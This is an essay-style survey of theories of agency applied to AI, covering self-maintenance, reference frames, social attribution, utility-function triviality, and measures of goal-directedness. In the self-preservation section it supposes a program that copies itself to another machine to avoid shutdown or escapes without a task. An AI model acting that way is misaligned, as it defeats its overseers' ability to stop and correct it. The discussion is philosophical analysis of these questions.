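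ChatGPT also fails on normativity, in their view. It doesn't risk falling apart if it acts badly, and engineers supplied the loss function that shaped it. They add that it can often identify its mistakes when asked, but doesn't recognize them unprompted. This evidence is weak for the accounting program, which reads the test results and corrects its edits without waiting for a person to complain. Their point about risk still applies, since the program can notice that it has failed without being any worse off.

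Barandiaran and Almendros think a chatbot partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. It does nothing until it gets a prompt, and they compare its operation to rolling down a fixed path. But each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so it changes the path as it goes. They conclude that it is an automaton that can take part in conversation. They accept that language models with the right extensions may already be "autonomous agents" if the term means only systems that complete long tasks efficiently without supervision.

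*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts their conclusion and combines it with a theory of social interaction in which making sense of something together requires two autonomous agents. This has the awkward consequence that a person and a chatbot can't do this, even though millions of people treat chatbots as conversation partners every day.

### What memory, tools and self-preservation would change

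Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. External memory and tools both increase the asymmetry, because they make more of what happens depend on what the program did earlier, but they don't make the program's existence depend on its success.

A goal that persists from one session to the next wouldn't do so either. Suppose the accounting program keeps a file that says "reduce errors in the monthly accounts" and reads it every morning. If someone replaced that sentence with its opposite, the program might work just as steadily toward more errors, and nothing about what it needs to keep itself running would make that a mistake.

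Resistance to shutdown looks more like a concern for survival. If an administrator tries to stop the program and it copies itself to another machine only to finish the repair, its survival is a means to a goal that a person gave it. If it also escapes when it has no task, it comes closer to the bacterium. "OpenLife" defines lifelike autonomy as acting in a way that contributes to one's own continued existence, which would cover the escape. The 2009 definition also requires the program to be a network of processes that keep one another going, and one escape doesn't show that.

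A stronger case would be a program that sold its services and rented its own server with the income. The program could run only while it had money for the server, and it could earn that money only by running. Running out of money would be bad for the program much as running out of sugar is bad for a bacterium. If the program also looked for new customers whenever its balance fell, it would seem to meet every part of the 2009 definition. Its weights would survive on a disk even if this loop stopped, but that doesn't seem to rule out self-maintenance. Laboratories keep bacteria in freezers for years and revive them, and nobody concludes that bacteria don't maintain themselves.

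Critics might object that the program depends on machines it did not make. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) answers a similar objection to the idea that language models could be alive. It argues that people often misunderstand self-replication as requiring an entity to build itself from scratch. Organisms don't meet that standard, since people can't make their own vitamin C. This answers a demand for complete self-sufficiency, but Barandiaran and colleagues require only that a system's activity help sustain it. The ordinary accounting program does help sustain itself in one sense, because the company would stop paying for it if it were useless. But the company decides whether to keep it running, just as the cat decides whether to warm her kitten.

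### Whether agency needs metabolism

Metabolism may be essential to agency, or it may just be how agency first arose. Barandiaran and colleagues hold the second view. They count living systems that have to regulate their interactions as agents, but they don't think agents have to be alive. An agent could instead be made up of patterns of brain activity, habits or social customs that sustain one another.

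They have good reason to allow this, because human goals often conflict with metabolism. A hunger striker, for example, deliberately acts in a way that harms her body. On their account, she can be maintaining a different kind of individual made of habits and commitments, which she strengthens each time she acts on them. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) likewise traces agency from the self-maintenance of the first cell-like structures to human autonomy. Including individuals made of habits makes the theory more plausible for people, but it also makes artificial agents harder to rule out. A network could develop self-sustaining habits without any metabolism if it kept learning from its own actions, though it couldn't form those habits in its weights if the weights were frozen.

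Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, argues against the claim that robots can't be agents because agency requires metabolism. She thinks its proponents infer what agency could be from the agents we happen to know, and that neither evidence nor conceptual analysis justifies this inference. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, also distinguishes the simplest agent we know from the simplest that could exist, but thinks that anyone who wants to build an agent has to study how biology produced them. The two views are compatible, since biology could be the best guide to building agents even if it isn't the only way to produce them.

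A robot that finds its own electricity and replaces its worn joints with spare parts would be a serious candidate for agency under the 2009 definition. It needs power to repair its joints and working joints to reach a socket, so a flat battery would be bad for the robot itself as well as for its owner. It would be a candidate even though it buys its parts from a factory and most of them would last for years if it stood still.

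Whether the robot followed its own norms would depend largely on how it carried out repairs. If a separate module compared each joint with the factory's specification, the norm would arguably be the factory's. To test this, engineers could change the specification so that the new joints drained the battery. A robot that regulated itself by its own needs would stop fitting them. But a bacterium might keep swimming toward a sugar that had become poisonous, so a test strict enough to exclude the robot could exclude the bacterium too. Moreno and Etxeberria ask both whether people could build an organization like the natural one and whether agency could rest on different principles. The robot fits the second possibility better, and the objections to counting it as an agent are mostly about how much of itself it maintains.

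Hossaini, of King's College London, thinks such systems could be dangerous without being very intelligent. He says current AI systems pursue only the goals people assign them. But he thinks agency of a biological kind could emerge in digital systems, as it did in bacteria and insects long before advanced cognition evolved. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of this agency may even be an intended safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms can also revolt.

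### Where the agent ends

Barandiaran and colleagues say that mutual dependence gives an objective criterion for what belongs to a system, but the criterion can include too much. A beaver depends on its dam for protection, and the dam would eventually collapse if the beaver stopped repairing it, so their definition seems to make the dam part of the beaver. They themselves ask whether features of the environment that repeatedly depend on an agent should count as part of it. The same question arises for the program that pays for its own server, since a small hosting company might depend on those payments.

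One could require a closer dependence, for example that the processes stop within minutes of being separated. This would exclude the dam, but someone would have to choose the time limit. The choice needn't be arbitrary, because a cell's reactions depend on one another in far more ways than a beaver and its dam do. Clear cases would therefore get the same result under any sensible limit, but the result for the robot and the self-funding program might depend on which limit was chosen.

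Observers can also choose whether to describe the relation between a system and its surroundings as asymmetrical. We can treat a bacterium's tumbling rate as a condition that it adjusts, which makes the bacterium the source of the change. Or we can treat the rate as one more variable that affects the surroundings and is affected by them, which makes the relation look symmetrical. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this choice is often up to the modeler and call for a more principled criterion, while Abel and colleagues hold more generally that the conditions for agency depend on a reference frame. Ideally, according to "Defining Agency", someone could use the definition to find the agent, its environment and its norms in a set of equations without knowing what the variables represent, but the paper acknowledges that its definition doesn't yet meet this standard.

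## Agency as relative to a chosen frame of description

Abel and colleagues, most of whom study reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, think no definition is enough on its own to identify the agents in a set of equations. They argue that the question of whether a system is an agent has no answer until someone makes several choices, which together form a reference frame.

Dennett's only test of whether a system is an agent is how well the intentional stance predicts its behavior. Abel and colleagues treat predictive success as one possible principle for selecting a frame. On their view, someone who uses a different principle could reach a different verdict without making a mistake.

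### The four choices

Abel and colleagues start from the conditions in "Defining Agency", but they split the condition about norms into two conditions, having goals and adapting to pursue them. They argue that each of the four resulting conditions requires a choice.

The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person is holding a stick. If he is using it to feel his way through a dark room, we naturally count the stick as part of him, but if he is running his fingers along it to find a crack, it is part of his surroundings. The choice of boundary can change what we say about the system. Suppose a program uses random numbers to pick its moves. If the random-number generator is inside the boundary, the program behaves randomly, but if the generator is outside, the random number is just another input, and the program always responds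 to the same inputs in the same way.

The second is how to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' finding that including or omitting a causal variable can change what counts as an agent.

The third choice is which goals to take seriously. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behavior alone can't exclude such goals, since even a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. To exclude them, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

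The fourth is what counts as adapting. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so it matters what that something is. A game-playing network with frozen weights makes different moves in different positions. The network adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means responding differently when the same position comes up again.

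### Is the choice arbitrary?

We can set out their argument as follows:

1. A system has agency if and only if it has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to pursue them.
2. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice.
3. Each of these choices is arbitrary.
4. Therefore, whether a system has agency depends on arbitrary choices.

Abel and colleagues defend weaker claims than the second premise. They say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that the choice of causal variables sometimes changes the verdict. Some systems may therefore get the same verdict in every plausible frame. That verdict could still be relative to a frame in one sense, just as physicists measure the speed of light in a frame but get the same result in all of them.

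The third premise is more doubtful, as the comparison with a train passenger's speed shows. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometers an hour while the train moves at 100, her speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. If she bumps into someone standing in the aisle, they collide at 5 kilometers an hour in either frame, because 105 − 100 = 5, so the choice of frame doesn't change how much the collision hurts.

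If "arbitrary" means only that the system itself doesn't dictate the choice of frame, agency could be relative to a frame and still factual, as velocity is. If it means that no choice is better than any other, the third premise doesn't follow from the need to choose. Abel and colleagues don't seem to accept the premise in that second sense, since they call some boundaries plausible and some goals meaningless, and ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They could reply that any principle for ranking frames is itself a choice, but preferring simple theories to complicated ones is also a choice, and few people conclude from this that chemistry is arbitrary.

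Changing what counts as a goal may well change what "agent" means, whereas switching from the train to the ground doesn't change what "speed" means. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped counting as one. We don't need to say that being a planet is relative to a frame, because the old and new definitions pick out different properties. A realist could say the same about agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) divides agency into levels and notes that researchers may differ over which level qualifies, which sounds like a disagreement about what the word "agency" means.

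Abel and colleagues expect that we will still need a frame however we define agency. This is plausible for boundaries, because even with an exact definition we have to choose what to apply it to. It is less plausible for goals, since a definition that specified exactly what counts as a goal would leave us nothing to choose.

The passenger moves at 105 kilometers an hour relative to the ground even if nobody measures it, so her speed is objective although it depends on a frame. This is also a counterexample to Kagan and colleagues' objection that agency can't be objective if it depends on a frame. A frame doesn't need an observer to select it, so this view avoids Barandiaran and colleagues' regress, in which every individual needs an observer to mark it out.

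### Making the frame exact

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they neither rigorously define a reference frame nor formally prove that agency depends on one. Nobody has a rule for converting judgments about agency from one frame to another, like the rule physicists use to convert speeds.

Control engineers had a similar problem with the word "adaptive" in the 1960s. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopedia article from that period, describes adaptation as a relation between a controller, the system it controls and a purpose. The designer or observer assigns the purpose, so every controller is adaptive in some sense. But once people agree on a point of view, they can use well-defined procedures to determine how adaptive a controller is. The article attributes much of the early controversy to engineers who took different classifications for granted.

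One of its procedures is to give the controller the same task repeatedly. The controller is adapted to the task if its performance is always satisfactory, and potentially adaptive if its performance eventually becomes satisfactory and stays that way. A stricter test requires that adapting to one task never destroy the controller's ability to adapt to the others.

Suppose our game-playing network's task is to beat an opponent who always plays the same opening trap, and the network falls into it every time. Then the network isn't even potentially adaptive to this task. But if each task is to find a good move in a given position, the network may already be adapted to nearly all of them without ever changing. In the article's words, it would be "a very good, but static, controller". Engineers who disagree about whether the network adapts should therefore first check whether they have the same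 tasks in mind.

A later paper made part of the frame mathematical. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent relative to an interface, which consists of a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations influence its actions, and its empowerment is how much its actions can influence its later observations. They build on a measure called directed information. From observations O to actions A over n steps, it is

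I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n.

Each term measures how much the observations so far tell us about the next action beyond what the earlier actions already told us.

Suppose a thermostat gets one reading, which is equally likely to be "cold" or "warm". If it always switches the heating on for "cold" and off for "warm", the reading carries 1 bit of information about the action. If it does the opposite one time in ten, the reading carries about 0.53 bits. A broken thermostat's reading carries zero bits, because its output is always the same.

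The paper speculates that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. By that test, the broken thermostat is not an agent given this interface, and we can tell without deciding whether 20 degrees is its goal. But the paper also proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. So if a working thermostat is an agent, the room it heats is one too. Anyone who finds that absurd will want a further condition, probably one about goals, and the interface doesn't specify what counts as a goal.

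A frame can also be factually wrong. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes a toy world in which an outside schedule determines what happens. A modeler who treats the schedule as the system's own choice will calculate that the system has 1 bit of control, but the correct figure is zero. This is only a small simulation, but it shows that we can sometimes reject a frame for misdescribing what causes what.

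Choices like these affect our five cases differently:

| Case | Choices that favor calling it an agent | Choices that count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | Rolling downhill is a goal, its weight is the source of its movement, and bouncing off a stump is adapting | Only goals that help us predict it count |
| Thermostat | Switching the heating is adapting | Only a change in its rule for switching is adapting |
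| Bacterium | Tumbling less often as sugar increases is adapting | Only learning is adapting |
| Game-playing network | Making a different move in a different position is adapting | Only making a different move in the same position is adapting |
| Accounting program | The boundary includes the loop, memory and tools | The boundary includes only the frozen weights |

Treating the rock as an agent requires three strange choices at once, whereas treating the accounting program as one requires only a boundary that most engineers would draw anyway. This difference is real, even though both verdicts depend on the chosen frame.

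### Agency as something people attribute

Many social scientists also think agency is relative, but relative to people and their practices. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle criticize computer scientists for treating agency as something a system has to a greater or lesser degree. They follow the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who ask how people distinguish agents from other things and when people start to treat AI systems as agents.

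Timaite and Castelle use the distinction that the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman draw between flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behavior, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame one's behavior and recognize one's rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the mid-1990s. All six covered control and the design of behavior, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included duties, and none included praise or blame.

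They apply the same idea to experiments on whether language models deceive people. A researcher who tells a model to want a certain result and then looks for deception is already treating it as something that should follow instructions and can account for its actions. By their relational standard, language models are agents, "but only for these researchers". They suggest asking users whether they would blame a program for a failure, expect it to account for its actions, or exchange gifts with it. If these questions sound absurd, people aren't yet treating the program as an agent in the full social sense.

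This explains some things that a formal frame leaves out, such as why companies might benefit from calling their products agents. Customers who blame the agent may not blame the company. But Timaite and Castelle go further and call agency meaningless without reference to social accountability. A castaway whom everyone believes dead might build a raft, though nobody praises her, blames her or expects anything of her. She is surely still an agent. Timaite and Castelle could answer that people would hold her accountable if they found her, but then her agency depends on how people would treat her, and we can ask what about her would make this treatment appropriate.

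Their own argument raises the same question. They say that blaming a current AI program may seem pointless because it can't keep learning. That reason concerns the program itself, and it would count against blaming the program even in a community where everybody did so.

### Two kinds of relativity

If agency is relative to a formal frame, anyone can adopt any frame, and nobody's opinion affects the result. Two engineers who draw different boundaries around the accounting program can both be right, and each can check the other's work. If agency is relative to a community, the evidence is what people do, such as whom they blame and what their courts decide. A change in the law could then make the program an agent without any change to its code. The program could also be an agent in one country but not in another, and an engineer couldn't change this by redrawing a boundary.

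A chosen frame of description and objective facts can work together, as they do with speed limits. Legislators measure a car's speed relative to the road and decide how fast is too fast, but the law doesn't determine how fast a particular car is going. A regulator could similarly decide that, for questions of liability, an accounting program includes its tools and memory. It would still take an experiment to find out whether that larger system changes its behavior when its edits stop working.

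The sentence "This system is really an agent" means different things on these views. If agency is relative to a formal frame, "really" can reasonably be read as "in every frame we have reason to use". The bacterium comes closer to meeting that standard than the thermostat does. If no frame is better than any other, "really" adds nothing. If agency is social attribution, a speaker can use the sentence to report that a community holds the system accountable or to urge the community to start doing so. Someone who says the whole community is mistaken must then be appealing to another community's standards or asking this one to change. She can't mean that everyone has overlooked a fact about the system, though people who say "really" usually mean that.

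## Whether any behavior can be said to maximize some utility function

Abel and colleagues hold that someone has to choose which goals to take seriously. Every system maximizes the expected value of some utility function, so the usual definition of an agent in economics and computer science, which seems to avoid this choice, makes everything an agent. On that definition, an agent acts to maximize its expected utility, and its goals are the outcomes its utility function ranks highest.

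### The triviality proof

Let a history be everything that a system observes and does, in order, and let π be the system's policy. Define a utility function U as follows:

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is one that π could produce at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π is certain to produce a history with utility 1. No history has a higher utility, so the system maximizes expected utility.

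The proof works for any system. A rock maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it rolls when pushed and otherwise lies still. The accounting program maximizes one that gives 1 to histories in which it issues the commands it would issue anyway. Testing the program in more situations can't rule out this function, because π already covers what the program would do in all of them.

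A reward of zero for every outcome also fits any behavior, because it makes all actions equally good. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed this out in 2000, in their work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior. Zero reward is useless because it doesn't distinguish what the system did from anything else it could have done. U does, but only because we copied the system's behavior into it.

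The proof doesn't affect every theory of agency. Kenton and colleagues require that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and assigning a utility function to a rock doesn't make the rock meet that requirement.

### What coherence theorems leave open

Suppose a collector pays a dollar to exchange painting A for B, another to exchange B for C, and a third to exchange C for A. She now has her original painting and three dollars less. Decision theorists have proved, roughly speaking, that anyone who avoids all losses of this kind must act as if she were maximizing expected utility. Some writers on AI have concluded that advanced systems will be goal-directed, because they will presumably be hard to exploit. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejects this inference in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*.

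AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* outlines an argument that coherence arguments don't rule out any behavior, because a system could have a utility function that ranks its actual history above all others. On this view, a system can be coherent without being goal-directed.

Even the collector fits a utility function. If she started with ten dollars, her trades imply

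U(A, $10) < U(B, $9) < U(C, $8) < U(A, $7).

This is a contradiction only if we also assume she prefers having A and ten dollars to having A and seven. Most people do, but no coherence theorem implies that she does, and she may just enjoy trading.

Katja Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these arguments still give some reason to expect goal-directed systems, by which she means systems that consistently make certain favored outcomes more likely. One could also argue that if developers reward a program for working software, training will tend to remove any preference for going around in circles. This is a good reason to expect the accounting program to care about results, but it depends on a premise about how developers train AI systems. Someone who accepts it can still agree with Shah about what the theorems prove.

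### Why simplicity is not enough

The natural response to the triviality proof is to prefer simple explanations. "It wants to win at chess" is much shorter than U, which contains a list of every move the program would make. However, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for simplicity can lead to absurd conclusions when we don't know how rational a system is.

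Suppose a father loses to his daughter at chess every week. He could be a weak player who is trying to win, or a strong player who is trying to lose. To represent such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can produce π regardless of its input.

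Three absurd pairs always fit:

- The planner ignores the reward and produces π, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for the action in π and 0 for any other.
- The planner takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the action in π and 0 for any other.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce π if we add a line that applies the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. A program for each absurd pair requires only the program for π and a few more lines, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

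A sensible account of a person probably requires more information. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy π includes what each person would pay. A sensible pair must also specify what the chocolate was really worth to each person, which means deciding how much of the price was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that this requires a lot of information that isn't in π, partly because people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational.

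The result about opposites is firmer. If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the pair still produces the same behavior and is about as simple as before. So we can't use simplicity to determine whether the father wants to win or to lose. All these results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short.

More observation won't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows π perfectly. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which we can't derive from behavior. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann also think people must already share many of these assumptions, because people so often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong.

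### Agents and devices

One way to make progress is to specify in advance how an agent chooses actions given its goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) assume that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal, and ask whether this explains a system's behavior better than a direct description of how the system responds to its inputs. They call the system a device if the direct description explains its behavior better.

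Describing a thermostat as a device is about as simple as describing it as something with a goal. The policy network in AlphaGo, a Go program, also reacts to its input without searching ahead, but a description of it as a device would be far longer than "it wants to win" because it would consist largely of a huge list of weights.

To compare the descriptions exactly, Orseau and colleagues take a sequence of inputs x and outputs y. They combine all the devices they are considering into one prediction, giving each device d a weight w(d), and do the same for agents with different goals u:

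M_device(y | x) = Σ w(d) P(y | x, d)

M_agent(y | x) = Σ w(u) P(y | x, u)

An agent with goal u takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The method averages over values of ε, so an agent can make mistakes, but frequent mistakes make its goal a worse explanation. If devices and agents are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_agent(y | x) / (M_agent(y | x) + M_device(y | x)).

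They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responds to what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and to its last move, in one of four directions. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A device assigns one of four moves to each context, so specifying one takes 24 × 2 = 48 bits. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons, and specifying which one takes 2 bits.

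If both descriptions predicted a path equally well, this 46-bit difference would favor the agent by a factor of about 70 trillion. In practice the advantage is smaller, because a short path involves only a few contexts, and the device mixture in the experiments uses bits only for those. The first time the triangle is in a given context, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4, which adds 2 bits. If the triangle keeps making the same move in that context, the move's probability rises to 2/5 the second time and 1/2 the third, so repetitive behavior takes few bits to describe as a device.

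The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under each description. A lower value means the description predicts the path better, and a difference of 1 means one description makes the path about 2.7 times as likely as the other does.

| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
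| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon is an agent. The fourth result depends on allowing agents to change their goals. If they could not, the triangle's loss as an agent would be 92.1, and it would count as a device.

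The method gives the random triangle a 92 percent probability of being a device, but this is misleading because the agent and device descriptions both do worse than pure guessing. Guessing assigns each of the 100 moves a probability of 1/4, for a total negative log-probability of 138.6, and both descriptions score higher, which is worse. The method divides all the probability between agents and devices, so it cannot reject both.

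The result also depends on which goals are considered. A triangle that follows the walls is almost certainly a device by this method, although Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, a goal that wasn't among their four. If they had added a goal for every possible device, as the triviality proof does, specifying one of those goals would have taken 48 bits, and treating the triangle as an agent would not have shortened the description. The method avoids making everything an agent by counting the bits needed to specify a goal. It resembles Dennett's test for real patterns, which also compares the lengths of descriptions.

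Orseau and colleagues also propose a more general version without a fixed list of goals or devices. It includes every device that a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so an agent's description as a device is longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of that program. However long we watch, the evidence for agency can't exceed this limit, which depends on the programming language.

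Penalizing slow programs weakens the limit, because planning takes time. But it may also make nearly everything look like an agent, since the method doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalizing complicated goals more, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. They call the resulting probability subjective and say that it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

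### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a score instead of a probability. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

This requires a prediction for imperfect agents as well as perfect ones. For each level of expected utility that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

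MEG(π) = max E[Σ (ln q(D | observations) − ln (1/n))].

The sum is over the system's decisions D, q is one of these policies, n is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best predicting policy also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, so

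MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, because each one is another chance to gather evidence.

If every outcome has the same utility, all policies achieve the same utility, and the most random of them chooses every action with equal probability, so the measure always gives a score of 0. The score is also 0 if the system can't affect the outcome, and doubling all the utilities doesn't change it. But a mouse that always avoided the cheese would score 0.69 with a utility function that rewards getting it, so the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than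 chance would fix this.

If we don't know what the mouse wants, we can take its highest score over a whole class of utility functions. The result then depends on the class. The table shows how the scores change for four mice as we allow utility to depend on different things:

| Mouse | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on the mouse's direction | Utility depends on the cheese's position and the mouse's direction |
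| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every mouse with a fixed response to what it sees gets the highest possible score, even one that always goes left regardless of where the cheese is. As in the triviality proof, a utility function that can depend on both variables can reward whatever the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions. For the same reason, they say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

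In their experiments, a program crosses a windy grid from one corner to another while avoiding a cliff. As they made the program choose more of its moves at random, its score for the reward they had set fell from 2.4 to nearly 0. The highest score they found for any utility function over positions on the grid fell from 26.1 to 0.1.

They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and scored a program that was optimal for each version:

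| Squares in the goal | Score for the reward they set | Highest score found for any utility function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first column of scores mostly falls because the program is more likely to reach an easier goal by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The second stays high because the program always heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were the only ones. With a large goal, the highest-scoring utility function is therefore not the one for which the program was optimal. In the first row, the reward that MacDermott and colleagues set scores higher than the utility function their search found, so the search missed one it should have found. They say that the search gives only a lower limit.

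The score also depends on where a system spends its time. Two programs that differ only in their first move could end up in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help separate true goals from those that fit only the situations observed so far.

### Do language models have a utility function?

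In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of a utility function to 23 language models from before 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 percent, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

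They didn't expect perfect consistency, so they gave each outcome a range of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

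Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function predicted models' choices between pairs of outcomes increasingly well as the models got larger. It could easily have failed to, because only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of choices fit a ranking. With 500 outcomes, recording an arbitrary choice for every pair would take 124,750 bits, while a ranking that settles every choice takes only about 3,800. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Deciding each pair by coin toss would produce cycles in about a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 percent.

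Larger models came closer to expected utility in other ways too. The value they gave to a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 roughly matched the average of the values they gave to individual Democratic candidates winning. They also tended to value situations for what they would probably lead to, but this effect disappeared when the experimenters used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

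Critics could object that the models' answers partly depend on the format. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and they argue that always choosing one letter is how the models express indifference. This is plausible, since a person who must choose between two equally good things may take the first. But a program that ignored the outcomes and always answered "A" would also count as indifferent to everything, and a utility function that assigns zero to every outcome would fit it. The evidence for a utility function therefore has to come from pairs where a model chooses the same outcome in both orders. Larger models did so more often. The rankings of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it also stayed similar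 when the experimenters changed the language, wording or labels, or put the question after a long software engineering task.

It is harder to show that the models pursue what they rank highly. A reference book could rank 500 outcomes consistently without pursuing any of them. The most relevant test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The ranking therefore often predicts answers to open questions, but naming a painting is not an attempt to save it. If the accounting program used one of these models, evidence that the ranking also predicted which files the program edits would make it a better sign of a goal.

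Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their results are evidence that the models' evaluations are consistent, which the triviality proof doesn't establish for every system. The results don't show that the models are agents in the sense of acting to bring about what they rank highly.

### Who chooses the restriction

These studies all avoid triviality by restricting in advance what a goal can be about. Orseau and colleagues limit goals to four balloons, MacDermott and colleagues to a chosen set of variables, and Mazeika and colleagues to 500 descriptions. Finding a utility function that fits a system's behavior is informative when the allowed functions could have failed to fit, and it is more informative the fewer behaviors they can fit.

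An observer chooses which variables a utility function is defined over, but there is a good reason to exclude functions that merely repeat a system's policy. We can't learn anything about the system from them that we didn't already put into them, and the desires Dennett made up for his lectern had the same flaw. This reason doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it doesn't select a single set of variables. A general preference for short descriptions doesn't either, because a description's length depends partly on the language used.

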